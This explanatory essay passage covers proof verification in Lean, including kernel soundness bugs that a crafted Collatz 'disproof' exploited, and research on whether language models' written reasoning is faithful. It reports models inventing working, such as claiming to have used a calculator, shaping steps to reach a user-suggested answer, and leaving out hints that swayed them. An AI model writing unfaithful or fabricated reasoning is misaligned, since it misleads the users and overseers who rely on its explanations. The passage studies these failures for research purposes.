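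The exported proof is a file of about 62 gigabytes, written in the core language. A Lean source file can run its own programs while Lean compiles it, so a hostile one could interfere with a kernel running alongside it. Checking the export avoids this danger because it can't run anything, according to the full statement reprinted in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), a Chinese news report.

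The joint statement lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported file, but ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reported that two further checks with that kernel were still running on November 22. Either way, the official kernel had already accepted every file separately, and other kernels had accepted the complete export.

The last row of Sutherland's table is about whether Alpöge had proved the right statement. The standard formal version of the hypothesis is in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Under it, every complex number *s* at which the zeta function is zero, except −2, −4, −6 and so on, must have real part 1/2. It also excludes *s* = 1. The zeta function has no value there, but a function in Lean must return something for every input, so Mathlib gives it one.

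*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described this formal statement the year before, so it was not written to suit Alpöge's proof. Members of the Lean community put the statement in a file that imports only Mathlib, and two separate tools, comparator and a mode of con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. People therefore had to judge one short definition and the library definitions it relies on instead of 17 million lines.

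None of this explains why the hypothesis is true. The mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted by ENTER.CO, considered the formal proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human understood it yet.

### When the checker is wrong

In July 2026 Lean's kernel accepted a false proof about the Collatz conjecture, which nobody had proved or refuted. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

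On July 25 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", made with AI assistance, that contained no "sorry", and Lean accepted it. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* reports that nanoda accepted it too, and that many other proof assistants, including Isabelle, have had bugs of this kind. According to an account by Lean's developers, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of "False" on July 28, and the developers had a fix an hour after Gopinathan reported the problem. False is the statement that by definition has no proof. Anything follows from it, so a kernel that accepts a proof of False can be made to accept any theorem.

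According to the release notes from Lean (2026), the kernel had failed to check one part of certain complicated definitions of data types. Nanoda didn't have that flaw, but it had an unrelated one, which someone else had independently reported and its maintainers had only just fixed. Kumar's file exploited both. According to the same notes, the kernel's flaw could also get a false proof past comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from an untrusted source.

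Lean (2026) had fixed another flaw on July 22, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. It could be exploited only if hostile code ran in the same process as the kernel, so it didn't affect comparator. Lean's August 2026 release notes list five soundness bugs, including these two. Two of the five, one of them the Collatz flaw, could get past comparator unless the user also ran an outside checker such as nanoda. In September Lean (2026) fixed three more problems that developers had found by using AI to attack the kernel.

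The usual defense is to run several kernels written by different people. Hindustan Times argues that a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another. This is a good argument for accidental errors. If an honest proof had a one in a thousand chance of hitting a bug in each of two kernels, and the bugs were unrelated, it would get past both about once in a million times. But Kumar's file got through because someone had designed it to exploit both flaws, even though they were unrelated. Against a deliberate attack, a second kernel helps only if the attacker doesn't know of a flaw in it. Each extra kernel still makes the attack harder, and Lean's developers responded to the Collatz episode by promising more testing and more independent kernels.

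A stronger defense is a kernel with a proof of its own soundness. According to the joint statement on the Riemann hypothesis, two checkers, con-leche and con-ron, have formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, assuming set theory is consistent. The lean4lean project aims for a similar guarantee, but its verification was still unfinished when *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* appeared, after the Collatz episode. The unfinished parts included the kind of definition that the official kernel had mishandled. For the Riemann proof, lean4lean therefore counted only as another independent kernel.

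A sound checker doesn't have to be complete, meaning it may give no verdict on some valid proofs. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36.0 gave no verdict on the Riemann proof because it used a type of definition they didn't support, so Sutherland had to use a newer version of con-leche. The five files that first ran into lean4lean's step limit had nothing wrong with them. A user who treats "no verdict" as "invalid" will reject some valid proofs even if the checker rejects none.

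Some formal proofs also bypass the kernel for large calculations, which can be too slow to run inside it. Instead, an author may write a program, prove that it is correct, compile it and have Lean accept the result. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture used this method for one calculation. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) reports another such proof, about the fewest multiplications needed to multiply two small matrices. The method requires trusting the compiler as well as the kernel. In a deliberate test described in the paper, Lean accepted a proof of False because the compiled program came from an older version of the definition it was supposed to match. The paper's second proof of the same result has the kernel do every calculation.

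Rechecking a finished proof with the official kernel catches a narrower set of problems. *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* notes that a second run can reveal that Lean skipped a check the first time, but that a bug in the kernel will be present in both runs.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Even a kernel that has been proved sound can't check whether a theorem means what its author intended. Suppose a shop wants a proof that its discounts never push a price below zero. The claim is false if a discount can be larger than the price, since 3 − 5 is −2. A programmer might state it in Lean for the natural numbers, which are 0, 1, 2 and so on: for every price *p* and discount *d*, *p* − *d* is at least 0. Lean will accept a proof of this because its subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. The theorem is valid, but the shop's price could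 still fall below zero when a discount is larger than the price.

Contradictory assumptions have a similar effect. If a theorem assumes that a number is both larger and smaller than 10, any conclusion follows, and the proof may still be correct.

A placeholder in a definition can also make a theorem meaningless. González (2025), in *MENTA v6*, announced a full Lean formalization of a condition equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, "verified without sorry". Michael Rothgang replied by quoting a comment in the code that labeled the zeta function as a stub, or placeholder. A theorem about a placeholder proves nothing about the real zeta function, and searching for "sorry" won't reveal the problem because the gap is in a definition rather than the proof.

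People can test a definition by seeing what follows from it. Loeffler and Stoll's project stated the Riemann hypothesis in Lean and also used Lean's definitions of the zeta function and related functions to prove a classical theorem of Dirichlet about primes. If the definitions had been badly wrong, that proof would probably have failed. A subtle mistake is still possible, but Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis is much better supported than one whose definitions were written for a single project and used nowhere else.

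Vetting is harder when there are many statements. *Stratonovich Waves Driven by Space-Time Gaussian Noise* (2026) is a book with a Lean companion. A program confirmed that the companion's proofs of all 3,653 theorems prove the statements in a separate file. The author relied on an AI review to check that those statements match the book. The kernel guarantees the proofs, but this check depends on how accurately a language model can compare the statements with the book's mathematics.

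The original question can also contain a mistake, as some of the Erdős problems did, and a faithful formal version would repeat it.

### Translating an ordinary argument

Most people who want their reasoning checked don't write in Lean. A language model can translate an argument from ordinary language into Lean, which researchers call *auto-formalization*, but the kernel then checks the translation, not the original argument. In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) built such a system for undergraduate mathematics, tried it in a classroom, and studied how 23 participants used its feedback to revise their proofs.

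A student types a proof or uploads a photo of handwritten work. A language model resolves ambiguous wording and splits the text into the smallest statements that stand on their own. Other models translate these statements into Lean and try to prove each claim formally. Lean checks the result, and another component translates the result back into ordinary language. The student sees a green mark beside each claim that Lean verified, and a yellow mark and an error message beside each claim that failed. Assumptions are always green, because a student may assume anything.

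A yellow mark can mean that the student made a mistake, that the system mistranslated a correct sentence, or that it translated the sentence correctly but couldn't find a formal proof of it. In the last two cases, a correct step is marked yellow even though the kernel worked correctly. A yellow mark in LeanSide is therefore weaker evidence of an error than a mismatch in casting out nines.

A green mark can mislead as well. Suppose a student writes that if *n*² is even, then *n* is even, "because the square of an even number is even". The conclusion is true, but the reason supports only the converse. The student needed to show that an odd *n* gives an odd *n*². A model trying to produce a proof that Lean accepts could leave out the student's reason and prove the conclusion correctly. Lean would accept the proof, and the student would not learn that the original argument was wrong. Guo and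 colleagues treat such silent repairs as failures, and they set out to make LeanSide follow the student's own argument. Most earlier systems aimed only to produce a formal proof that Lean would accept.

A proof can also be valid in Lean but leave out a step that the course expects students to show. LeanSide therefore gives a separate warning when a verified step is too large.

LeanSide translates its Lean version of each step back into ordinary language and shows it next to what the student wrote, so that students can catch mistranslations. Students who know Lean can also open the code. The others have to rely on the translation back, and an error in it could hide an error in the Lean version.

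## Whether the written working is how the model got its answer

A proof checker's result doesn't depend on where a proof came from, but people who read a language model's working usually treat it as a record of how the model reached its answer, because it looks like one. When they find a wrong line, they tend to think they have found where the model went wrong. They are right only if the working is *faithful*, meaning that it matches what produced the answer. Faithfulness is a matter of degree, and it is separate from correctness, since even a correct explanation may not be how the model got its answer.

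### How a model adds 36 and 59

A language model represents text as lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of *layers*. Each layer does some arithmetic on the lists and passes new ones to the next layer. These numbers are the model's internal states. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced the patterns in these states that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company had released in 2024, used to add 36 and 59.

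The model used two routes at once. One combined "about 36" with "about 60" and reached a sum near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, which is 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together these give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach that method, but neither of the two routes includes a carry. According to the researchers, the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do sums through a different process, so its explanation need not match its calculation.

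The researchers also checked that the last-digit route influences what the model writes. The same "6 plus 9" pattern was active when the model completed a citation to volume 36 of a journal whose volumes count from 1959, which puts the volume in 1995. When they replaced it with the pattern for "9 plus 9", the model wrote 1998. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) reports a similar division of work in other models, where some components approximate the size of the sum while others compute exact remainders, such as whether the sum is odd or even.

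This matters when someone tries to explain a wrong answer. Suppose the rough estimate for 36 + 59 had come out at 88. The nearest number ending in 5 is 85, so the model would presumably have written 85 instead of 95. A person would say that it forgot to carry the 1, but that explanation would be wrong, because the model's method doesn't involve carrying.

On harder problems, Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes made up its working. One problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't compute directly. In one case it wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none, and the researchers found no sign of any real calculation. In another, the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model gave the cosine as 0.8, which leads to 4, although the true value is about 0.755. When the researchers changed the suggested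 answer, the working changed to match it. On an easier problem that needed only the square root of 64, the model found 8 whatever the user suggested. If someone tells a model which answer they expect, the model may write its working to reach that answer, so the working may not be independent support for it.

The researchers chose these examples because their tracing method worked on them, and it fails on many others. The examples show that such mismatches happen, but not how often.

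### Why a model can add correctly and still pass a wrong sum

Small models often fail to notice an error such as 5 + 8 = 16, even when they can work out that 5 + 8 is 13. Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *The Validation Gap*. They used two versions of Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3 Mini, all of which anyone can download. Each model read a word problem with a solution such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples" and had to judge the solution valid or invalid straight away.

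Researchers can find the parts of a model that produce the verdict by running the model once on a faulty solution and once on a correct one, then copying the output of one component from the first run into the second. If the verdict moves toward "invalid", that component helps detect the error. Bertolazzi and colleagues used a faster approximation of this procedure. In all four models they tested, less than 0.1% of the connections between components were enough to reproduce the verdicts.

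Some of the most important components, which the paper calls consistency heads, compare the digits of the sum's result with those of the final answer. In the example above, 16 and 13 differ, so the model can flag the solution. But the comparison doesn't involve adding 5 and 8, so it doesn't detect the error in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples."

The models' scores fit this account. The researchers tested them on pairs of solutions, one faulty and one correct, and counted a pair as right only if the model judged both correctly. When the error appeared in one place, the general version of Qwen 2.5 got about 60% of pairs right and the mathematical version about 99%. When the same wrong number appeared in both places, the general version's score fell to about 12%, mostly because it called faulty solutions valid. The other models also had great difficulty with repeated errors. Yet all four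 gave the correct sum every time when they had to complete the equation themselves.

The fault seems to arise because the models compare the digits in their middle layers, before higher layers have finished the addition. Bertolazzi and colleagues tested this by taking the internal state from layer 22 of the general Qwen model, where the sum is available, and adding it back in at layer 1. The model's accuracy on repeated errors rose by around 81 percentage points, while its accuracy on single errors stayed about the same. This is good evidence for the explanation, because changing the suspected cause largely removed the fault.

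Solvers also usually repeat their errors. A solver that gets 16 for 5 + 8 will normally carry the 16 into its next line, so a verifier that looks only for mismatches will miss many of the errors it most needs to catch. But the experiment covered only single-digit sums and small models, and it did not let the models write out the addition before judging it. Larger models may combine the two processes better.

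### Reading the right answer from inside the model

The correct sum can be present inside a model even when the model writes a wrong one. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan showed this in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) using *probes*, small programs trained to read a particular quantity from a model's internal states. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, 800 additions of three-digit numbers, chosen so that it got half wrong. Most of its errors were in the hundreds digit, so they trained the probes to read that digit.

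One set of probes learned to predict the digit the model was about to write, and the best of them were right about 92% of the time. Another set learned to predict the correct digit and was right more than 90% of the time, even though the model was right in only half the cases.

To test whether the probes had simply learned to add, Sun and colleagues trained other probes to read the two original numbers from an early layer. These probes read each digit with 88% to 100% accuracy. If the probes for the sum could add, they should also have done well at that layer, but they succeeded only in deep layers. Even so, Sun and colleagues think the deep layers probably hold partial, noisy information about the right sum, which the probes learn to clean up and the model fails to use fully.

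One kind of error detector compares what the model will write with what it should write. Such detectors were right more than 90% of the time on plain additions, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Without further training, they were right about 85% of the time on the individual steps of word problems.

Finding an error was much easier than getting the model to fix it. In a test on 685 steps from word problems, the best detector flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 correct ones. The researchers then told the model that the flagged step looked wrong and had it redo the calculation. With the most successful wording, the model corrected 21 of the 178 wrong steps (11.8%) and changed none of the 22 correct ones. Detectors like this also need access to the model's internal states, which companies don't normally give users.

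### Changing a step to see whether the answer changes

Tracing a model's internal states is slow and often fails, so most tests of faithfulness use only what the model writes. In the most direct test, researchers alter a step in the working. If the answer depends on that step, the answer should change too.

In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) built tiny models that learned to solve problems such as 5 × 6 − 10 by writing 30 − 10 and then 20. If someone changes the 30 in the written working to 40, a model that relies on that step will answer 30, while one that works directly from the original problem will still answer 20. Without such a change, both models write the same thing, so a reader can't tell them apart.

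The models learned to rely on the written step when their training examples were correct or nearly so. Once the share of examples with a wrong step passed a threshold, they learned to skip the step and work directly from the problem, which now predicted the answer better. The exact threshold means little for commercial models, which are much larger and learn from ordinary text. But ordinary text also contains right answers with faulty working, so some commercial models may have learned to skip steps for the same reason.

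Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, put arithmetic errors into the long chains of thought that some models write before answering. They tested Qwen3-4B and versions of DeepSeek-R1 in three sizes, the largest with 32 billion parameters. For each problem, GPT-5 wrote the beginning of the chain of thought, including an error such as 3 + 4 = 6, and the model under test continued from there. In one case the chain of thought carried the error through to a total of 20 dollars, but the model gave the correct final answer, 18 dollars.

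On grade-school problems, the R1 models reached the wrong conclusion in their chain of thought and then gave the right answer in 55% to 78% of cases. They openly corrected the error in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B, by contrast, openly corrected 42.7% of the errors on these problems and 81.9% on a harder set.

The models might have memorized the answers, or ignored the chain of thought and solved the problem from scratch. Phan and colleagues therefore tried new problems that the models couldn't have memorized. In another test they hid the question, so that the model had only the faulty working. In a third they made the answer start with "Based on my thinking above". The models still made silent corrections in every case. The researchers also found a direction in the models' internal states that separated runs with silent corrections from ordinary ones. Shifting the states in that direction made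 the models better at identifying mistakes, and shifting them the opposite way made them worse.

A verifier who rejected the R1 models' answers because of the planted errors would have rejected a correct answer more than half the time. But planted errors are a poor guide to the errors models make by themselves. When R1-8B worked on the grade-school problems without interference, its chain of thought reached a wrong conclusion on 17.5% of them, and it then gave the right answer in only about one in nine of those cases. The other models recovered even less often. A likely reason is that a model's internal states contradict a planted error such as 3 + 4 = 6, which it would rarely write itself, whereas they helped to produce the errors it makes on its own.

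### Asking the same question both ways round

Another test checks whether a model answers related questions consistently. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) asked models to compare two things, such as the release dates of two films, and then asked again with the two swapped. If the answer to "Is X later than Y?" is yes, the answer to "Is Y later than X?" must be no.

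Gemini 2.5 Flash failed this test on a question about the Ajay, a river in India, and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When the researchers asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, the model wrote that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and correctly answered no. It gave that answer 198 times out of 200. When they asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it wrongly answered no 126 times out of 200. In one of these replies, it wrote that "south of" means little for places on different continents. If it had been following the rule it gave for the first question, it would have answered yes to the second.

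The researchers used 4,834 pairs of questions and collected ten answers to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model was much more accurate on one version than on the other (a gap of at least 50 percentage points) and the failure fitted a general lean toward yes or no on that type of question. The rates for some of the 15 models they tested were:

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
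|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 0.04% |

These models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them. Models that reason at length before answering did well, but newer models weren't always better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking had four times the rate of the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although the two were about equally accurate.

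The lowest figures in the table need some caution because Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of their pairs are still ambiguous. Two failures out of 4,834 could both come from badly worded questions. Ambiguity had clearly affected the earlier rates, which ran from 3.2% to 19.6% before the researchers improved their filter.

There is also a more innocent explanation for some of the failures. Different wording may lead a model to recall different facts, in which case it could be reasoning faithfully from a bad memory. In about half of the unfaithful pairs, the model did cite different facts for the two versions, such as two release dates for one film, without otherwise changing its argument. In a further 18% or so, it used the same facts and changed the argument, as Gemini did with the river, and bad memory can't explain those. (Both figures are medians for the models with at least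 30 unfaithful pairs.)

The study also found unfaithful steps in solutions with correct answers. One problem, from the Putnam competition for university students, was to find every positive whole number *n* for which 2*a*ⁿ + 3*b*ⁿ = 4*c*ⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a solution for *n* = 1. For *n* = 2 it tried *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, which makes the left side 14, so no whole number *c* works. It then wrote that "after careful examination of the constraints" there were no solutions for any *n* from 2 upward. That is true, but the model had tried only one pair of values. When the researchers showed the same model this step in a new conversation, it classified the deduction as invalid.

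### Answers that come before the reasoning

If a model's answer is fixed before it starts to write, its written reasoning can only justify that answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for such cases in five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a statement contains an anachronism, whether a social action is acceptable, whether a sentence about sports is plausible, and whether a conclusion follows from its premises.

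The researchers trained probes to predict the model's final answer from its internal state just before the first word of the reasoning. They measured how often a probe gave a higher score to a random case in which the model would answer yes than to one in which it would answer no. On this measure, guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The results were about 0.99 or more for anachronisms and social questions, 0.81 to 0.96 for sports, and 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction.

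Logical deduction was also where written reasoning helped most. It raised Gemma 2 9B's score, for example, from 65.4% to 89.6%. So the models seem to decide on an answer early when they can find it without writing, and to use the writing when they can't. Larger models can usually multiply three-digit numbers without writing, so any working they show may have played no part in the answer. They need written steps to multiply five-digit numbers, so in that case the writing must contribute.

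A model's early internal state can predict its answer without causing it. To test for causation, Cox and colleagues pushed the models' internal states toward the opposite answer while the models wrote their reasoning. This often changed the answer, more often than equally strong pushes in unrelated directions. The reasoning then adapted to the new answer. For example, one model, pushed toward yes on a question about Lionel Messi, wrote that he was a basketball player. In a model trained to reason at length, pushes of either kind rarely changed the answer.

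The early answer was not always final. For 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, replacing the reasoning with three dots changed the answer in at most 20% of cases. But when the researchers replaced it with reasoning that contained a mistake, every model changed its answer on more than half of the anachronism questions. On these questions, the models could reach their answers without the reasoning, yet they often followed a misleading argument when given one.

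### Leaving something out

Many claims that chains of thought are unfaithful rest on another test, in which researchers add a hint to a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B." If the model switches to B without mentioning the professor, they count its reasoning as unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) ran this test on three small models in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, and at least 80% of the switches counted as unfaithful.

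Zaman and Srivastava object that this treats an incomplete explanation as an unfaithful one. A chain of thought compresses a large calculation into a few sentences, so it has to leave things out. An explanation that doesn't mention the professor may still describe other reasons that led the model to B.

In one experiment, researchers gave each model many attempts at the same question. With 16 attempts, Gemma 3 4B had nearly a 90% chance of mentioning the professor in the hint at least once, while the two Llama models stayed below 50%. For subtler hints, such as black squares beside the suggested answer, more attempts made little difference for any of the three models.

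Another experiment further supports their objection. A model had seen the hint and written reasoning that didn't mention it. The researchers attached that reasoning to the original question, without the hint, and the hinted answer still became more likely. So the hint had shaped the reasoning, and the reasoning had helped shape the answer rather than merely justifying it afterward. They found similar effects in the larger Llama 3.3 70B and in Qwen3-32B, though in Qwen3-32B only on one of two sets of questions.

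This is a fair correction to the claim that unmentioned hints make the reasoning worthless as an explanation. It is less reassuring for someone who has a single answer and wants to know whether it has independent support. That person needs to know that the professor's opinion influenced the model, and an incomplete explanation leaves them as unaware of this as a false one would, even if one of 16 attempts might have mentioned it.

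A careful reader can't reliably spot unfaithful reasoning from the text either. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) compared several detection methods on five sets of examples. They averaged each method's accuracy on faithful and unfaithful reasoning, so that guessing would score 50%. A language model that read only the text averaged 57.5% on reasoning from Qwen3, and scored below 50% on one set. The researchers' own method, which tracks changes in the reasoning model's internal states as it writes, averaged 74.9%.

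### What checking an unfaithful argument can settle

Many disputes are about whether an answer is right, and a written argument can prove an answer whether or not it describes how the model found it. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it carried the 1 misdescribes how it added 36 and 59, but still proves that the sum is 95. Mathematicians could likewise confirm the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture without knowing how Claude Fable 5 had found it.

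To judge an argument, a verifier has to find out whether its premises are true and whether the conclusion follows from them. Cox and colleagues sorted the reasoning from their experiment in this way:

| | The conclusion follows | The conclusion doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| **All premises are true** | Sound reasoning | Non-entailment |
| **At least one premise is false** | Confabulation | Hallucination |

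The claim that Messi plays basketball is a confabulation, a false premise from which the conclusion does follow. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's step from one case to every *n* is a non-entailment. A reader can catch the first error by looking up the fact and the second by asking what justifies the step, without knowing anything about the model's internal states. Only an argument in the top left cell establishes its conclusion, even if the model settled on the answer before writing anything.

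Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that chains of thought are better for discounting unreliable answers than for certifying correct ones. That is too pessimistic about mathematics, where a reader can sometimes check every step, but it fits most other subjects well. An argument that one job candidate is better than another depends on which of their qualities the model mentions, and every statement can be true while the selection is slanted. Asking about the same two candidates in the opposite order, in a new conversation, might expose a slant that closer reading won't.

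Whether the written working is faithful matters a great deal when someone is trying to work out why a model made a mistake or whether it will make it again. In a conventional program, the written steps produce the answer, so a programmer who corrects a faulty line in a payroll program changes every later payslip. If a user corrects a language model's account of how it added 36 and 59, the model may well apologize and write a better one, but it will still add the next pair of numbers by combining a rough estimate of the sum with its last digit.

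## Asking a model to check and revise its own answer

The easiest way to check a language model's answer is to ask the same model to review it. After the model answers, the user or a program sends a prompt such as "Review your answer and correct any mistakes" and takes the revised answer as final. In some versions the model writes a critique before it revises. Researchers call the procedure *intrinsic self-correction* if the model receives no new information, such as a calculator's output, a search result or a hint from someone who knows the answer.

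A review can have four outcomes. A right answer can stay right or become wrong, and a wrong answer can become right or stay wrong. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted all four for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, on the 1,319 grade-school word problems in a test called GSM8K:

| | Right after review | Wrong after review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right at first** | 186 | 44 | 230 |
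| **Wrong at first** | 381 | 708 | 1,089 |

The review corrected 381 wrong answers and changed 44 right ones to wrong. Those 44 were 19.1% of the answers that had originally been right. Overall, the model gained 337 right answers, and its accuracy rose from 17.4% to 43.0%.

To predict when a review will pay, let *A* be the share of answers that are right at first. The recovery rate *R* is the share of wrong answers that the review repairs, and the harm rate *H* is the share of right answers that it spoils. Wrong answers make up 1 − *A* of the total, so repairs add (1 − *A*) × *R* to the accuracy. Right answers make up *A* of the total, so spoiled answers subtract *A* × *H*. This gives:

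change in accuracy = (1 − *A*) × *R* − *A* × *H*

For Llama-3.1-8B, that is 0.826 × 0.350 − 0.174 × 0.191, or about 0.256, which matches the counted gain apart from rounding.

A model that is 95% accurate might also repair 35% of its wrong answers and spoil only 2% of its right ones. On 2,000 questions, it would repair 35 of its 100 wrong answers but spoil 38 of its 1,900 right ones. That net loss of three right answers would lower its accuracy by 0.15 percentage points, even though its harm rate is about a tenth of Llama's. A review raises accuracy only if *R* / *H* is greater than *A* / (1 − *A*), so at 95% accuracy the recovery rate must be more than 19 times the harm rate. With Llama's rates, any model that started above about 65% accuracy would become less accurate.

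Something close to this happened with Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a Microsoft model that got 1,220 of the same problems right at first. It repaired 27 of its 99 wrong answers but spoiled 31 right ones. (Zhang limited the length of the reasoning, and the model hit the limit on about half of its first attempts, so it might do better with more room.)

### The claim that models cannot correct their own reasoning

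The best-known evidence against self-correction is *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, a Google DeepMind paper by Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023). It defined intrinsic self-correction, in which a model revises its answer without outside feedback, and tested it on four models of the time. On 200 GSM8K problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after a second. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, one review cut GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 38.1%. No model finished above its starting score on any of the tests.

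Earlier studies had reported gains, but some of them used the known right answers to stop the revision as soon as the model got a question right. That makes the harm rate zero, so the formula can't give a loss. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 95.5% to 97.5% with the same help, which only someone who already knows the answers can supply.

Another reported gain came from a poor first prompt. In a writing task with set requirements, the review prompt explained the requirements more fully than the first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues moved the full instructions into the first prompt, the first attempts scored 81.8, higher than the revised attempts had under the old prompt. Reviewing these new attempts lowered the score to 75.1.

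A weak first attempt probably also explains part of Llama-3.1-8B's large gain. The model initially scored 17.4% on GSM8K, while Llama-2 70B, an older but larger model, scored 62% on the sample used in 2023. Such a low score suggests that something in the set-up held Llama-3.1-8B back, and that the review partly served as a second chance to work the problem.

A review with a separate critique takes three calls to the model. The same number of calls could instead be used to answer the question three times and take a vote, which raised the accuracy of one version of GPT-3.5 on GSM8K from 76.7% to 82.5%.

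### What newer models do

The claim in the paper's title no longer holds as a general rule. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five newer models without any outside feedback. One task was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a long logical formula. Another was a varied set of hard reasoning problems with open-ended answers, and a third was a set of expert-level multiple-choice questions. The percentages of right answers before and after review were:

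| Model | Logical formulas | Hard reasoning | Expert questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2512 | 34.6 → 65.0 | 17.0 → 25.7 | 9.5 → 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 11.0 → 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 13.5 → 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 16.5 → 23.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 80.9 → 82.3 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

(Gemini Pro is Gemini 3 Pro Preview in the first two columns and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the third. On the expert questions, only the gains of DeepSeek and Flash Lite were statistically significant.)

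The logical formulas gave the largest gains and almost no harm. As with the unpaid invoices, a proposed solution is easy to check, in this case by substituting its values into the formula. Stav and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate how easy the answers were to verify for each type of problem in the hard reasoning set. Models gained more on the types rated easier to verify.

On the expert questions, by contrast, DeepSeek V3.1 changed nearly two thirds of its right answers to wrong ones, yet its score rose from 13.5% to 20% because it had so few right answers to lose. Some of that gain may be luck, since a model that keeps changing wrong answers to multiple-choice questions will sometimes pick the right option. A user who sees only the higher score might think that DeepSeek had become good at recognizing its mistakes.

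Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the strongest model in the study, had less to gain from reviewing its answers. On a multiple-choice version of the hard reasoning problems, it corrected about a quarter of its wrong answers and made 3.5% of its right ones wrong, raising its accuracy from 84% to 85%. That model dates from late 2025, and Google has since replaced it. A stronger model starts with fewer errors on any given test, so it must make fewer right answers wrong for a review to improve its score. A review could again be worthwhile on problems hard enough to lower the model's accuracy.

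### Differences between tasks and prompts

Zhang compared 29 models that anyone can download, though not every model on every task, and found that the effect of a review depended heavily on the task. A review lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, and for 10 of 28 on GSM8K. It lowered accuracy for 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, where the model must judge whether stated correlations support a claim about causes. On Corr2Cause, Qwen3-Coder-30B rose from 56.1% to 83.7%, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, from the same family, fell from 81.7% to 40.4%. The study doesn't include the commercial frontier models.

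The wording of the review prompt matters too. Zhang gave 11 models the same first answers to BoolQ questions, followed by one of five instructions. Two encouraged the model to keep its answer, two encouraged it to switch, and a neutral one asked for a quick double-check and told the model to change its answer only if the passage contradicted it. Average accuracy fell with all five instructions, but least with the neutral one. When the prompt pushed harder for a switch, the models corrected some additional wrong answers but changed a larger number of additional right answers to wrong ones.

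In the 2023 experiments, the drop in accuracy depended heavily on the prompt's wording. Llama-2's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62% to 43.5% when the model was told that the answer might be right or wrong and asked to report any serious problems, but only to 58% when it was asked to verify the answer and explain. Asking for problems can lead the model to report some even when the answer has none.

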